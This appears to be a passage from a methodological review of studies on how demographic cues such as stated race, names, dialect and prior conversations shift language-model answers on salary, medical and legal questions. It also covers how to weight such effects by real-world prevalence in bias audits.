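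Some of these seven effects are uncertain. When the researchers re-estimated the equation as a robustness check, the coefficients were similar, but only three were significant. After they added measures of length, vocabulary, syntax, sentiment and politeness, four were significant. For OLMo 2, the effect of guessing "Black" can't be separated from the effect of an explicit statement, because the model hardly ever guessed "Black" without one.

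### Dialect effects without a guess about race

OLMo 2 never classified a user as Black based on AAE, but its answers changed more with dialect than the other two models' answers did. When the same questions were written in AAE instead of SAE, it advised medical care about 8% more often, answered "yes" to legal questions about 4% more often, and recommended salaries about 8% lower. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the form of the language can change an answer without any measurable inference about race.

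Reading level can't explain this result. The researchers' equation predicts that the simpler AAE text would lower OLMo 2's salary recommendation by about $260, but the 8% difference amounts to $6,400 on an $80,000 salary. For health and legal questions, the equation predicts slightly fewer "yes" answers in AAE, but there were more.

The cause could be place names. The translations replaced some cities with nicknames, such as "Chi-Town" for Chicago, and a small model that didn't recognise the nickname might estimate local salaries incorrectly. This could not explain the change in health advice, since those questions don't name a city.

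It is also possible that OLMo 2 associates AAE with Black speakers but its answers didn't show it. The model didn't answer "Black" for about a third of the users whose prompts stated that they were Black, so its failure to do so for AAE is weak evidence that it lacks the association. Hofmann and colleagues found that models can attach racial stereotypes to AAE text that doesn't mention race. The result does show that asking a model to guess a user's race doesn't reliably predict whether dialect will affect its answers.

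In the other two models, race may have contributed. On the dialect prompts alone, Llama's salary recommendations were about $11,000 lower when it guessed "Black" than when it guessed "White", while GPT-5.2's were about $6,200 higher. But this analysis did not compare answers to the same question. If Llama guessed "Black" more often for users with low-paid jobs, the difference would be due to the jobs.

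### Six cues and ten personas

Weeber and colleagues left out dialect but tested more groups and models. Their ten personas cover three genders, four racial or ethnic groups and three age ranges, with one attribute per persona. Four of the six cues are a name or an explicit statement, placed in either the user's message or the system prompt. The other two are a previous conversation written by a person and one written by a model. The seven models are GPT-4o mini and two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5.

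Weeber and colleagues used 1,666 questions. Of these, 500 come from Kearney and colleagues, 500 ask whether a medical claim is true, and 500 are posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were at fault. The other 166 are requests to write about political issues. Kearney's questions cover five subjects, each counted as a separate task, which brings the total to eight tasks. Weeber and colleagues tested each task for differences by gender, race or ethnicity, and age, which gives 24 comparisons for every cue.

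When users stated their identity in their own message, the models treated at least two groups significantly differently in 20 of the 24 comparisons. They did so in nine with human conversations and in only one with names in the system prompt. The significance threshold was 1%, so even if names had no effect, there would be about a one in five chance of at least one significant result in 24 independent tests.

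The table shows three comparisons in more detail. Asterisks mark significant differences.

| Cue | Salary: aged 55 and over minus 18–34 | Medical care advised: Black minus White | Agreement with Reddit's verdict: Black minus White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in the user's message | +$7,849* | +8.9 points* | −4.0 points* |
| Stated in the system prompt | +$5,286* | +5.3 points* | −1.1 points* |
| Human conversation | −$177 | +1.3 points* | +1.2 points* |
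| Name in the user's message | +$58 | −0.1 points | +0.1 points |
| Name in the system prompt | +$78 | +0.2 points | −0.1 points |

On medical care, stated identities and conversations produce effects in the same direction but of different sizes. On the Reddit posts, both the direction and the size differ. An auditor who used stated identities would conclude that the models agree with the forum less often when the user is Black, while one who used conversations would conclude that they agree more often, and both results would be significant.

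Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model may treat an explicit statement of the user's identity as a request to tailor the answer, even if that identity is irrelevant to the question. A model might also assume that a user who says they are 60 has decades of experience and deserves a higher salary, although the question already states the user's experience.

Human conversations were not interchangeable with the other cues. In 12 of the 15 comparisons where conversations showed no significant difference, at least one other cue showed one. In the nine cases where conversations did show differences, another cue produced exactly the same pattern only twice, and it was a different cue each time.

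Some of the nine significant results for conversations may be false positives. Each persona had only five conversations, which the researchers combined with every question, and the test treated the thousands of resulting answers as independent evidence about the group. If one of the five "Black" conversations was about a topic that raises salaries, the test could detect a difference that five other conversations would not reproduce. Stated identities are less prone to this problem because the sentences are identical except for the group. Tonneau and colleagues used 50 conversations for each combination of race and gender, and found that the average answers for Black and White users were usually close to equal.

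### Why the reported correlations differ

Despite these disagreements, Weeber and colleagues report correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between the six cues. These aren't directly comparable with the correlations of 0.49 to 0.84 that Tonneau and colleagues found between different kinds of cue, because Tonneau and colleagues correlated the shifts from the answer without a cue, while Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves.

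Answers vary a lot between questions, whatever the cue. A model will recommend a higher salary to a surgeon than to a waiter whether it knows the user's name, race or neither. In the invented example with four symptoms, the correlation between name and dialect is 0 for the shifts but 0.995 for the final percentages. Weeber and colleagues use a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the answers, and for the final percentages in that example it would be exactly 1.

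More generally, let *B* be the variance between questions without a cue, *S* the variance of the shifts, and *r* the correlation between the shifts of two cues. If both cues have the same *S* and the shifts are unrelated to the original answers, then

correlation between answers = (*B* + *r* × *S*) ÷ (*B* + *S*).

Suppose the standard deviation is 30 percentage points for the answers to different questions and 10 for the shifts. Then *B* is 900 and *S* is 100, and a shift correlation of 0.49 gives an answer correlation of (900 + 49) ÷ 1,000, or about 0.95. This is within the range that Weeber and colleagues report, so the two sets of results are compatible.

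The high correlations between cues offer little reassurance about bias. Salary questions had the highest correlations of any task, all above 0.98, but the recommended salary rose by almost $8,000 with age under one cue and hardly changed under another. The correlations can stay high because adding the same amount to every older user's salary doesn't change the order of the jobs.

A high correlation between answers given under different cues shows that the question affects the answers much more than the cue does. To find out whether two cues would lead an audit to the same conclusion, researchers have to compare the group gaps that each cue produces.

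### Short answers and developer access

Nearly all of these questions must be answered with a yes, a no or a number. This makes millions of answers easy to compare, but a user would normally get several paragraphs, in which a model could explain its advice, ask about other symptoms or change its tone. Two users might both get a "yes" but very different explanations. Conversely, a small change in a model's confidence can turn a forced "yes" into a "no", but might barely alter a longer answer.

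Weeber and colleagues included one task with free-form answers, which asked models to write about political issues. Llama 3.3 70B rated the stance of each text from 1 to 5. Differences between groups were significant in three of 18 combinations of cue and attribute, compared with ten for medical advice and 11 for the Reddit posts. The yes-or-no questions about politics also had three, so the subject may matter more than the length of the answers, though the free-form task was small.

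*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) also compared stated identity with dialect in open-ended answers and found that the two cues had effects in different directions. The inconsistency between cues is therefore not just a result of limiting models to one-word answers.

The studies also accessed the commercial models through a developer interface. ChatGPT might respond differently to the same name or statement because it has its own system prompt, memory software and moderation. Tonneau and colleagues wrote the memory notes themselves and turned off GPT-5.2's reasoning to save money, so their results are evidence about that model with those settings.

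### Stated identity in the system prompt

Weeber and colleagues found larger differences between groups when an explicit statement was in the user's message than when it was in the system prompt. They suggest this is because the message comes later, closer to the question. Their result contradicts *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study that found more bias when the statement was in the system prompt. The disagreement matters because the two positions represent different situations. A user who types "I am 60" puts the information in a message, whereas a company that gives the model a user profile may put it in the system prompt.

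Neumann and colleagues tested six commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with users from 50 groups. They asked each model to write 200 words about each of the groups, and used software to rate how negative the descriptions were. If *s*(*i*, *j*) is the negativity of the description of group *j* written for a user from group *i*, the bias for group *j* is

*B*(*j*) = highest *s*(*i*, *j*) − lowest *s*(*i*, *j*),

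taken over all the users. They then averaged this over the groups described. It was higher with system prompts for every model except GPT-4o mini, where there was practically no difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the largest increase. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, it wrote that centrists perpetuate economic inequality. When the user said the same thing in a message, it gave a neutral description.

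The wording of the prompts could explain much of this. In the user's message, the cue was "I am" followed by the group. The system prompt named the group and added an instruction to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". A model that follows this instruction should write more partisan descriptions for a socialist. Neumann and colleagues changed the position and the instruction together, so we can't tell from their experiment which was responsible. Weeber and colleagues used similar wording in both positions and gave no such instruction.

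Some answers suggest that the system prompt had a strong effect. Gemini 1.5 Pro had to rank four patients for an organ transplant. When the system prompt said that the user was Black, it replied in an imitation of AAE and ranked the patients A, C, B, D. When the user mentioned being Black in a message, it replied in standard English and ranked them A, B, C, D. Other answers began as if the model belonged to the user's group.

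Neumann and colleagues measured such changes in ranking with Kendall's *τ*. Without ties, it is

*τ* = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs.

Four patients form six pairs, and only B and C changed places, so *τ* = (5 − 1) ÷ 6, or about 0.67. Across 40 such scenarios, explicit statements of the user's group changed the rankings more, compared with those without a cue, when they were in the system prompt than when they were in the user's message, for every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the prompt described the user's tastes and habits instead of naming a group, the larger models' rankings changed more if the description was in the user's message than in the system prompt.

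The studies also measured different outcomes. Neumann and colleagues looked at how models describe groups and how they rank other people. For the descriptions, they used the most extreme of 50 kinds of user. Weeber and colleagues compared average answers to questions that users mostly ask about themselves. A system prompt might affect the tone of an essay about centrists more than advice about a headache. Repeating either study with identical wording in both positions, with and without the extra instruction, would show how much of the disagreement is due to position.

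### Realism and experimental control

Explicit cues are the easiest to interpret, even though people rarely announce their race to a chatbot. "User is a Black male" and "User is a White male" differ by one word, so that word must be responsible for any difference in the answers. Tonneau and colleagues measured what each cue adds to a prompt besides a demographic signal. A stated identity lengthened the average prompt from 42 words to 49 and left its sentiment unchanged. Conversations lengthened it to 182 or 288 words and turned its sentiment from slightly negative to strongly positive, partly because they include the chatbot's cheerful replies. If answers differ after two conversations, the cause could be length, sentiment, the chatbot's earlier replies, or a topic that only one conversation mentions.

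Explicit cues also make it easier to interpret a finding of no difference. GPT-5.2 recognised 99% of the statements that a user was Black, so equal answers for Black and White users would mean that the model detected their race but did not use it. After real conversations, equal answers might only mean that the model had not detected the users' race.

Researchers can control the wording of a prompt without fully controlling how a model interprets it. Weeber and colleagues suggest that a statement of race may act as a request for tailored advice. This effect may differ between groups. For example, a White American who mentions their race may seem to be making a political point when a Black American who does the same would not. Replacing "White" with "Black" in a prompt can therefore change the user's apparent reason for mentioning race as well as the race itself.

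Despite the trade-off between realism and control, Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues and reporting the result for each one and the range across them, rather than a single average. They also recommend checking how well the model recognises the group from each cue. Weeber and colleagues also recommend several cues, and warn that very explicit ones may lead researchers to overestimate how much models personalise their answers.

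Using several cues will not by itself show which result is right. If an evaluation finds no gap when it uses names but a large one when users state their race, the average describes neither the users whose names the chatbot has stored nor those who state their race.

Researchers can reduce the trade-off by choosing a suitable comparison for each realistic cue, as Tonneau and colleagues did when they matched the Community Alignment conversations by opening message. For dialect, researchers could compare AAE with equally informal SAE. They could also combine cues, for example by adding "User is White" to some questions in AAE. If the dialect still changed the answers as much, the model's inference about the user's race probably wouldn't explain the change.

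## From a probe result to an effect on real users

A cue's effect on a group of users depends on how often it reaches the model and how much it changes the answers. A rare cue that changes answers a lot can therefore shift the group's average answer less than a common cue that changes them slightly.

### How prevalence enters the calculation

Suppose a cue raises the share of answers that recommend seeing a doctor by *d* percentage points. It occurs in a share *p* of one group's messages and a share *q* of another's. If both groups would get the same average answer *m* without the cue, their averages with it are *m* + *p* × *d* and *m* + *q* × *d*. The cue's contribution to the group gap is the difference between these:

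contribution = (*p* − *q*) × *d*.

In an invented example, the cue has an effect of 8 points and appears in 5% of one group's messages and 0.5% of the other's. It therefore adds (0.05 − 0.005) × 8 = 0.36 points to the gap between the groups. If each group sends a million messages, the cue changes about 4,000 answers in the first group and 400 in the second.

The formula assumes that the cue has the same effect in both groups. If it doesn't, the contribution is *p* × *d*(A) − *q* × *d*(B), where A and B are the groups. For example, women and men might each state their gender in 5% of messages, but "I'm a woman" might change the answer by 8 points and "I'm a man" by only 2. The contribution would then be 0.3 points.

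The formula also assumes that both groups ask the same questions, and that these resemble the probe questions. Users seem to state their age mostly when they ask about their health, so an effect measured on salary questions may apply to few of the messages that mention age. If the groups ask about different things, their average answers will also differ for reasons unrelated to the cue, and the formula omits that difference.

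The third assumption is that cues don't interact. A distinctive name and a dialect might each change an answer by 8 points because both lead the model to the same guess about the user. A message with both cues might then still change the answer by only 8 points. If 5% of a group's messages contain both, they would add 0.4 points to the group's average effect, but summing the separate effects would give 0.8.

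Researchers could avoid the first two assumptions by using real messages from each group. The model would answer every message as written, then again with the cue removed wherever it occurs. The average change in each group already reflects how often its members use the cue and what they ask. OpenAI similarly replayed real chats under different names, but this method uses only the cues that users supplied. Removing a dialect is harder than deleting "I'm 52" because it requires rewriting the message, which may change other things.

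Uncertainty about prevalence can easily exceed uncertainty about the effect. If we know only that *p* in the invented example is between 2% and 10%, the contribution could be from 0.12 to 0.76 points, and running the probe on millions more prompts would not narrow that range.

### Counting messages or people

A cue's prevalence can vary greatly depending on whether we count conversations or users. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) found that 34% of the English conversations in WildChat's first release involved generating fiction. When they counted only one conversation per user, the share fell to 7.1%, because 2% of the fiction users had produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations.

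Heavy users could distort a count of demographic cues in the same way. If 98 of 100 Black users write 50 messages each in Standard American English (SAE) and the other two write 2,500 each in African American English (AAE), about half of the group's messages are in AAE, but only 2% of its members use it. An 8-point effect of dialect would then change the average answer by about 4 points across messages, but by 0.16 points across users, counted equally. Researchers should therefore specify which average they are reporting.

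The most suitable unit for the formula is the share of answers for which the model received the cue, because the model can keep receiving a cue that the user typed only once.

### The case against dismissing rare cues

The 0.36 points in the invented example is an average over a group of people, most of whom never used the cue. For those who do use it, the effect is the full 8 points. If one of them includes it in 100 questions, about eight of the answers will be different.

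Such a pattern is hard to notice in a single answer. In *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out that responses that seem harmless individually can have a worrying cumulative effect when the same behaviour recurs throughout a conversation.

An average also gives every changed answer equal weight. Wrongly telling 40 people to ignore chest pain is worse than giving 4,000 people a slightly different list of restaurants. Rare cues may be concentrated in conversations about serious matters, since people tend to disclose personal facts when they think the answer depends on them. For example, a man might mention his sexuality to a chatbot only when he asks about an HIV test.

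A cue can also be rare because of bias. Some AAE speakers have learned to change how they talk to voice assistants, which often misunderstand them. If they do the same with chatbots, AAE will rarely appear in the logs, and the formula will give dialect a small contribution to the gap. That figure would omit the effort these speakers make to avoid their own dialect.

### How rare statements accumulate

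A statement that is rare in any one message may still be common over a user's whole history. If a message contains it with probability *r*, and messages are independent, the probability that it appears at least once in *n* messages is

1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*.

Zaman and Garimella's counts imply about 0.51% of messages for age and 0.09% for gender. Zaman and Hoque report that the median user in an overlapping set of donors wrote 427 prompts, and that the middle half wrote between 150 and 1,203. Combining these figures gives the following estimates.

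| Prompts written | States age at least once | States gender at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 53% | 13% |
| 427 | 89% | 33% |
| 1,203 | 99.8% | 67% |

Even if the rates are right, these percentages are probably too high, because some people mention their age often and others never do. Suppose half of all users state their age in 1.02% of messages and the rest never do. The overall rate is still 0.51%, but only 49% of users with 427 prompts would ever state their age, rather than 89%.

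The donated histories contain evidence of such clustering. About 34.5% of all messages contained personal information. If these were scattered at random, a typical user would reach the first one by the second or third message, less than 1% of the way through a history of 427 messages. The median user reached it 14% of the way through, which would be around the 60th message in a history of that length. These figures cover all kinds of personal information, so age or gender alone could be more or less clustered.

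The classifier's one-label rule probably makes the rates too low, but false detections accumulate across a user's messages. If a classifier wrongly detects a statement of gender in one message per thousand, about 35% of users with 427 prompts will have at least one false detection, slightly more than the 33% in the table. Counting users therefore requires much more accurate labels than counting messages does, or a person to check the detections.

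Memory makes accumulation more important, because a single saved statement can affect every later conversation.

### An evaluation step by step

An evaluator who wanted to estimate how a health chatbot treats Black and White Americans could proceed as follows.

1. Sample real use by group. Recruit users who report their own race and donate their histories, including memory notes, and record their age, region and how often they use the chatbot.
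2. Count the cues. For each group, measure how often a stated race, a distinctive name, AAE or another signal is in the text the model receives. Give the share of users as well as the share of answers.
3. Choose several cues. Include the common ones and any rare ones that occur in serious situations. Copy the wording and position from real conversations, so that a name which usually arrives in a pasted email is tested in a pasted email.
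4. Check what each cue signals and carries. Tonneau and colleagues call this a cue audit. It covers how strongly the cue leads the model to infer the group, how it changes the length, style or emotional tone of the text, and which other social attributes it plausibly conveys, such as class.
5. Test realistic tasks. Use questions from the sampled conversations, allow answers of normal length, and continue for several turns where users would.
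6. Report each cue separately, with the number of people who use it and the uncertainty in its effect.
7. Weight the effects by prevalence to estimate the average gap, and publish this estimate alongside the separate results.

The second step needs many people, not just many messages. For a cue in 0.5% of messages, 5,000 independent messages would give a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. But one person's messages tend to be alike. If each person contributes *b* messages, and *ρ* is the correlation between two messages from the same person, the number of messages needed is larger by a factor of

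1 + (*b* − 1) × *ρ*.

With 100 messages per person and a correlation of 0.05, the evaluator needs about 30,000 messages from 300 people. Collecting 1,000 messages per person would still require about 255 people, so adding people helps more than collecting longer histories.

The last two steps can give very different impressions of the same chatbot. The table shows invented results for advice to see a doctor. For simplicity, it leaves out cues that mark users as White.

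| Cue | Effect when present | Share of answers, Black users | Share of answers, White users | Contribution to gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User states that they are Black | +8 points | 0.5% | 0% | +0.04 points |
| Distinctively Black name in memory | −1 point | 10% | 1% | −0.09 points |
| AAE in the message | −4 points | 6% | 1% | −0.20 points |
| Total | | | | −0.25 points |

An evaluation that used only stated race would show that the chatbot is much more likely to advise Black users to see a doctor. When all three cues are combined and weighted by prevalence, it is slightly less likely to give them this advice. The total cannot replace the separate results, because opposite effects partly cancel out, and even a total of zero could hide large effects on two different groups of people.

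### Realistic tasks

Realistic cues are of limited use if the task is artificial. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) contrast "trick tests" with RUTEd (Realistic Use and Tangible Effects) evaluations. They checked whether a standard test of gender bias predicts how models behave on tasks closer to ordinary use.

The standard test gives a model the start of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and measures the probability that the next word is male (e.g. "he") or female (e.g. "she"). For the realistic tasks, models wrote a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a given occupation, a short profile of an imagined user of a product, or a simple paragraph for someone learning English. The researchers recorded the character's gender. They used 20 occupations in which most workers are women and 20 in which most are men.

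They calculated three scores from the probabilities of a male result, *P*(male), and a female one, *P*(female), for each occupation:

- neutrality = average of |*P*(male) − *P*(female)|
- skew = average of [*P*(male) − *P*(female)]
- stereotype = average of [*P*(stereotypical gender) − *P*(other gender)]

A high neutrality score means that the model is far from neutral, despite the score's name. A model that always gives every occupation its stereotypical gender, making nurses women and engineers men, scores 1 for neutrality, 0 for skew and 1 for stereotype. A model that makes every character a man scores 1, 1 and 0.

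The table shows the rank correlation between the standard test and each realistic task. A correlation of 1 would mean that both rank the models in the same order from least to most biased.

| Realistic task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average correlation between the standard test and the realistic tasks was 0.12. Someone who used the standard test to choose the least biased of three sizes of Llama 2 would have chosen correctly in three of the nine combinations of task and score, as many as expected by chance. The realistic tasks didn't predict each other well either, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18, so a model that writes balanced bedtime stories may still write unbalanced English exercises.

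These correlations are very uncertain. The study covered nine models, but the probabilities needed for the standard test weren't available for GPT-4 and Mixtral, so the table compares only seven. With seven models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the results can't rule out a moderate relationship. Still, nobody should assume without checking that the standard test works as a substitute.

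Lum and colleagues gave the model no information about the user and measured bias in the characters it invented, so their study is indirect evidence about demographic cues. But the same problem could easily arise with those cues. For example, a gap in medical advice might not predict a gap in cover letters.

The realistic tasks are also less realistic than their name suggests. Lum and colleagues chose them partly from media reports about how people use chatbots, and acknowledge that nobody has validated them for realism. They also did not test for tangible effects. They recommend drawing on collections of real conversations, such as WildChat, to build better tasks.

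### From a changed answer to a changed decision

Even a realistic task shows only what the chatbot writes. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that evaluators should also measure how the text affects the people who read it. For example, finding racial bias in a model does not show that the bias changes anyone's decisions.

The prevalence formula can include this step. Let *f* be the share of people who act differently when the advice changes. The cue's contribution to the gap in behaviour is then

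(*p* − *q*) × *d* × *f*.

If half of the users in each group follow the chatbot's advice about seeing a doctor, the 0.36-point gap in advice becomes a 0.18-point gap in visits. If one group has less access to doctors or less trust in chatbots, the gap in visits could be larger or smaller than 0.18 points, and could exist even if both groups received identical advice.

Ibrahim and colleagues make two other criticisms of conventional tests that apply to probes. Most tests examine a single response, but some behaviour appears only after several turns. Most also assume a "universal" user, but people differ in expertise, emotional state and how they treat the chatbot, and any of these may change its answers. A probe varies the user's group but usually keeps everything else about the user the same, so it would miss a gap that arises because one group asks follow-up questions and another accepts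 the first answer.

They propose designing tests around what users want and how they work with the model. A user may delegate a whole task, ask for suggestions on their own draft, write something with the model, or just chat. Demographic cues are likely to differ between these situations. Someone who delegates a job application will probably paste in a résumé with a name on it, while someone who is chatting may mention their children.

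Evaluators can study such interactions through chat logs, experiments with people, or simulated users. Ibrahim and colleagues consider logs the most realistic of the three and large enough to reveal rare events, but logs alone seldom establish causes. Experiments can, but they cost more. For example, participants could ask their own questions while the software randomly gives the model their name or withholds it. On dangerous topics, though, giving some participants worse advice may be unethical. Simulated users avoid that risk but can misrepresent marginalised groups, as Ibrahim and colleagues note.

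Once an experiment has shown that a certain difference in a chatbot's answers changes what people do, researchers can look for that difference with a cheap automated test, without recruiting new participants.

### Whom the logs represent

The first step of the evaluation, sampling real use by group, is the hardest to do with existing data. WildChat records no race, gender or age. According to *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025), WildChat users also could not create accounts, and the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations. WildChat therefore can't show how often a stored name or a remembered statement reaches a model.

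WildChat's users are also unusual. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared a later release of WildChat with conversations from Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. By the end of the periods they studied, writing text made up 55.3% of tasks in WildChat and 11.6% in Copilot, while simple factual questions made up 16.6% in WildChat and 49.2% in Copilot. WildChat users in general resembled the most active Copilot users, and later parts of the data contained many automated requests that followed identical templates.

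These differences would affect a count of demographic cues. Requests to write something often include a name or a personal story, which a factual question doesn't need. WildChat may therefore contain more of these cues than ordinary use does. But Copilot isn't a neutral standard either, because it was part of a search engine, which may explain why so many people used it to look up facts.

WildChat is also poorly suited to measuring accumulation, because it identifies users only by a coded version of their internet address. After removing addresses that seemed to belong to shared networks, Hicke and Tomlinson had 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses, or about 1.4 per address. Many of these addresses may belong to the same people using the chatbot at home, at work or on a phone.

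Using Copilot's more reliable user records, Hicke and Tomlinson found that individuals changed their habits very little over six months. Overall use changed much more because new users differed from earlier ones. Demographic cues could likewise become more or less common without anyone changing how they write. For example, statements of age may become more frequent if more older people start using chatbots. Researchers would need to repeat their counts as the user base changes.

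Other public collections have different weaknesses. *ShareChat* consists of conversations that people chose to share through public links, and they are probably less likely to share ones that contain personal details. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) partly solves the main problem by pairing conversations with each user's age, gender, education and occupation, but its description does not list race, and its participants are mostly young and well educated.

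People who donate their histories are not typical either. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), which collected histories from Americans, warns that donors may use AI more than other people and feel more comfortable sharing what they wrote. They may also leave out some conversations. If these are the most private ones, the counts will be too low for statements people consider sensitive, such as those about sexuality or religion.

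Weighting can correct some of this. About 77% of the donors in Zaman and Hoque's study were under 35. If users under 35 stated their age in 2% of messages and older users in 6%, the donors' average would be 2.9%. But if half of the chatbot's real users were 35 or over, the correct figure would be 4%. Weighting can't correct for differences within an age group between people who donate and people who don't, and it doesn't help with groups that have hardly any donors, such as the over-65s in that study.

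### Privacy

Demographic cues are personal information, so the usual methods of protecting privacy tend to remove them. Zaman and Hoque replaced names, places and phone numbers in the donated histories with generic labels. This protects the donors but makes it impossible to count how many had distinctive names. A language model could still infer most donors' country and gender from the remaining text, so redaction did not make it anonymous.

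Researchers could count the cues on a secure system before redaction and publish only the totals. Zaman and Garimella recommend restricting access to such data, using contracts that forbid identifying or profiling people, and checking what a model can still infer after filtering.

Rules that protect users' privacy can also prevent companies from reporting the effects of rare cues. Hicke and Tomlinson reported only averages that covered more than 200 Copilot users. Suppose 50 out of 10,000 Black users state their race. Under the same rule, a company could publish that 0.5% of Black users do so, because that figure covers all 10,000, but not the average advice the 50 received, which may be the most important result for them.

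Companies have the most complete records, but they may not know their users' race, and many users would object if companies tried to infer it. A company could instead ask volunteers about their race, gender and dialect, count the cues in their conversations, and release the totals for each group. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a study of emotional well-being that similarly paired analysis of millions of ChatGPT conversations with surveys of the users.

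### Circular group labels

Counting how many users in a group show a cue is circular if the same cue was used to assign them to the group. This can happen when nobody has asked users about themselves and researchers infer their group from their names or writing. For example, if researchers classify everyone with a distinctively Black name as Black, and nobody else, then 100% of "Black users" will have such a name, however common or rare these names are among Black people.

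The same error can greatly inflate the estimated gap. Suppose a log contains 200 Black users, of whom 20 write in AAE, and 800 other users, of whom eight do. The true prevalence of AAE is 10% in the first group and 1% in the second, so an 8-point effect of dialect contributes 0.72 points to the gap. If a classifier labels the 28 people who write in AAE as Black and everyone else as not Black, it puts 180 of the 200 Black users in the wrong group. The measured prevalence becomes 100% and 0%, and the estimated contribution rises to 8 points.

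By contrast, labelling errors that are unrelated to the cue make the estimated difference between women and men too small. In the experiment on donated histories, about 76% of the people the model labelled as women were women, as were about 21% of those it labelled as men. Suppose that 10% of women and 2% of men use some cue, regardless of how the model labels them. The cue would then appear among 8.1% of the people labelled as women and 3.7% of those labelled as men, so a true difference of 8 percentage points would be measured as 4.4. Unless researchers know how the errors relate to the cue, they can't tell whether their estimate is too high or too low.

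Using the tested model's own guesses as labels doesn't solve the problem. OLMo 2 never guessed from AAE that a user was Black, although its answers changed when questions were in that dialect. An evaluator who relied on its guesses would find no AAE among the users labelled as Black and would attribute the effect of dialect to other groups.

Self-reported identity avoids this circularity because it does not depend on what people type to the chatbot. If only some users report their identity in a survey, researchers can use their answers to measure how often the inferred labels are wrong, separately for people who do and don't use each cue. They can then use those error rates to correct the estimates for everyone else, if the users who answered the survey are similar to those who did not.
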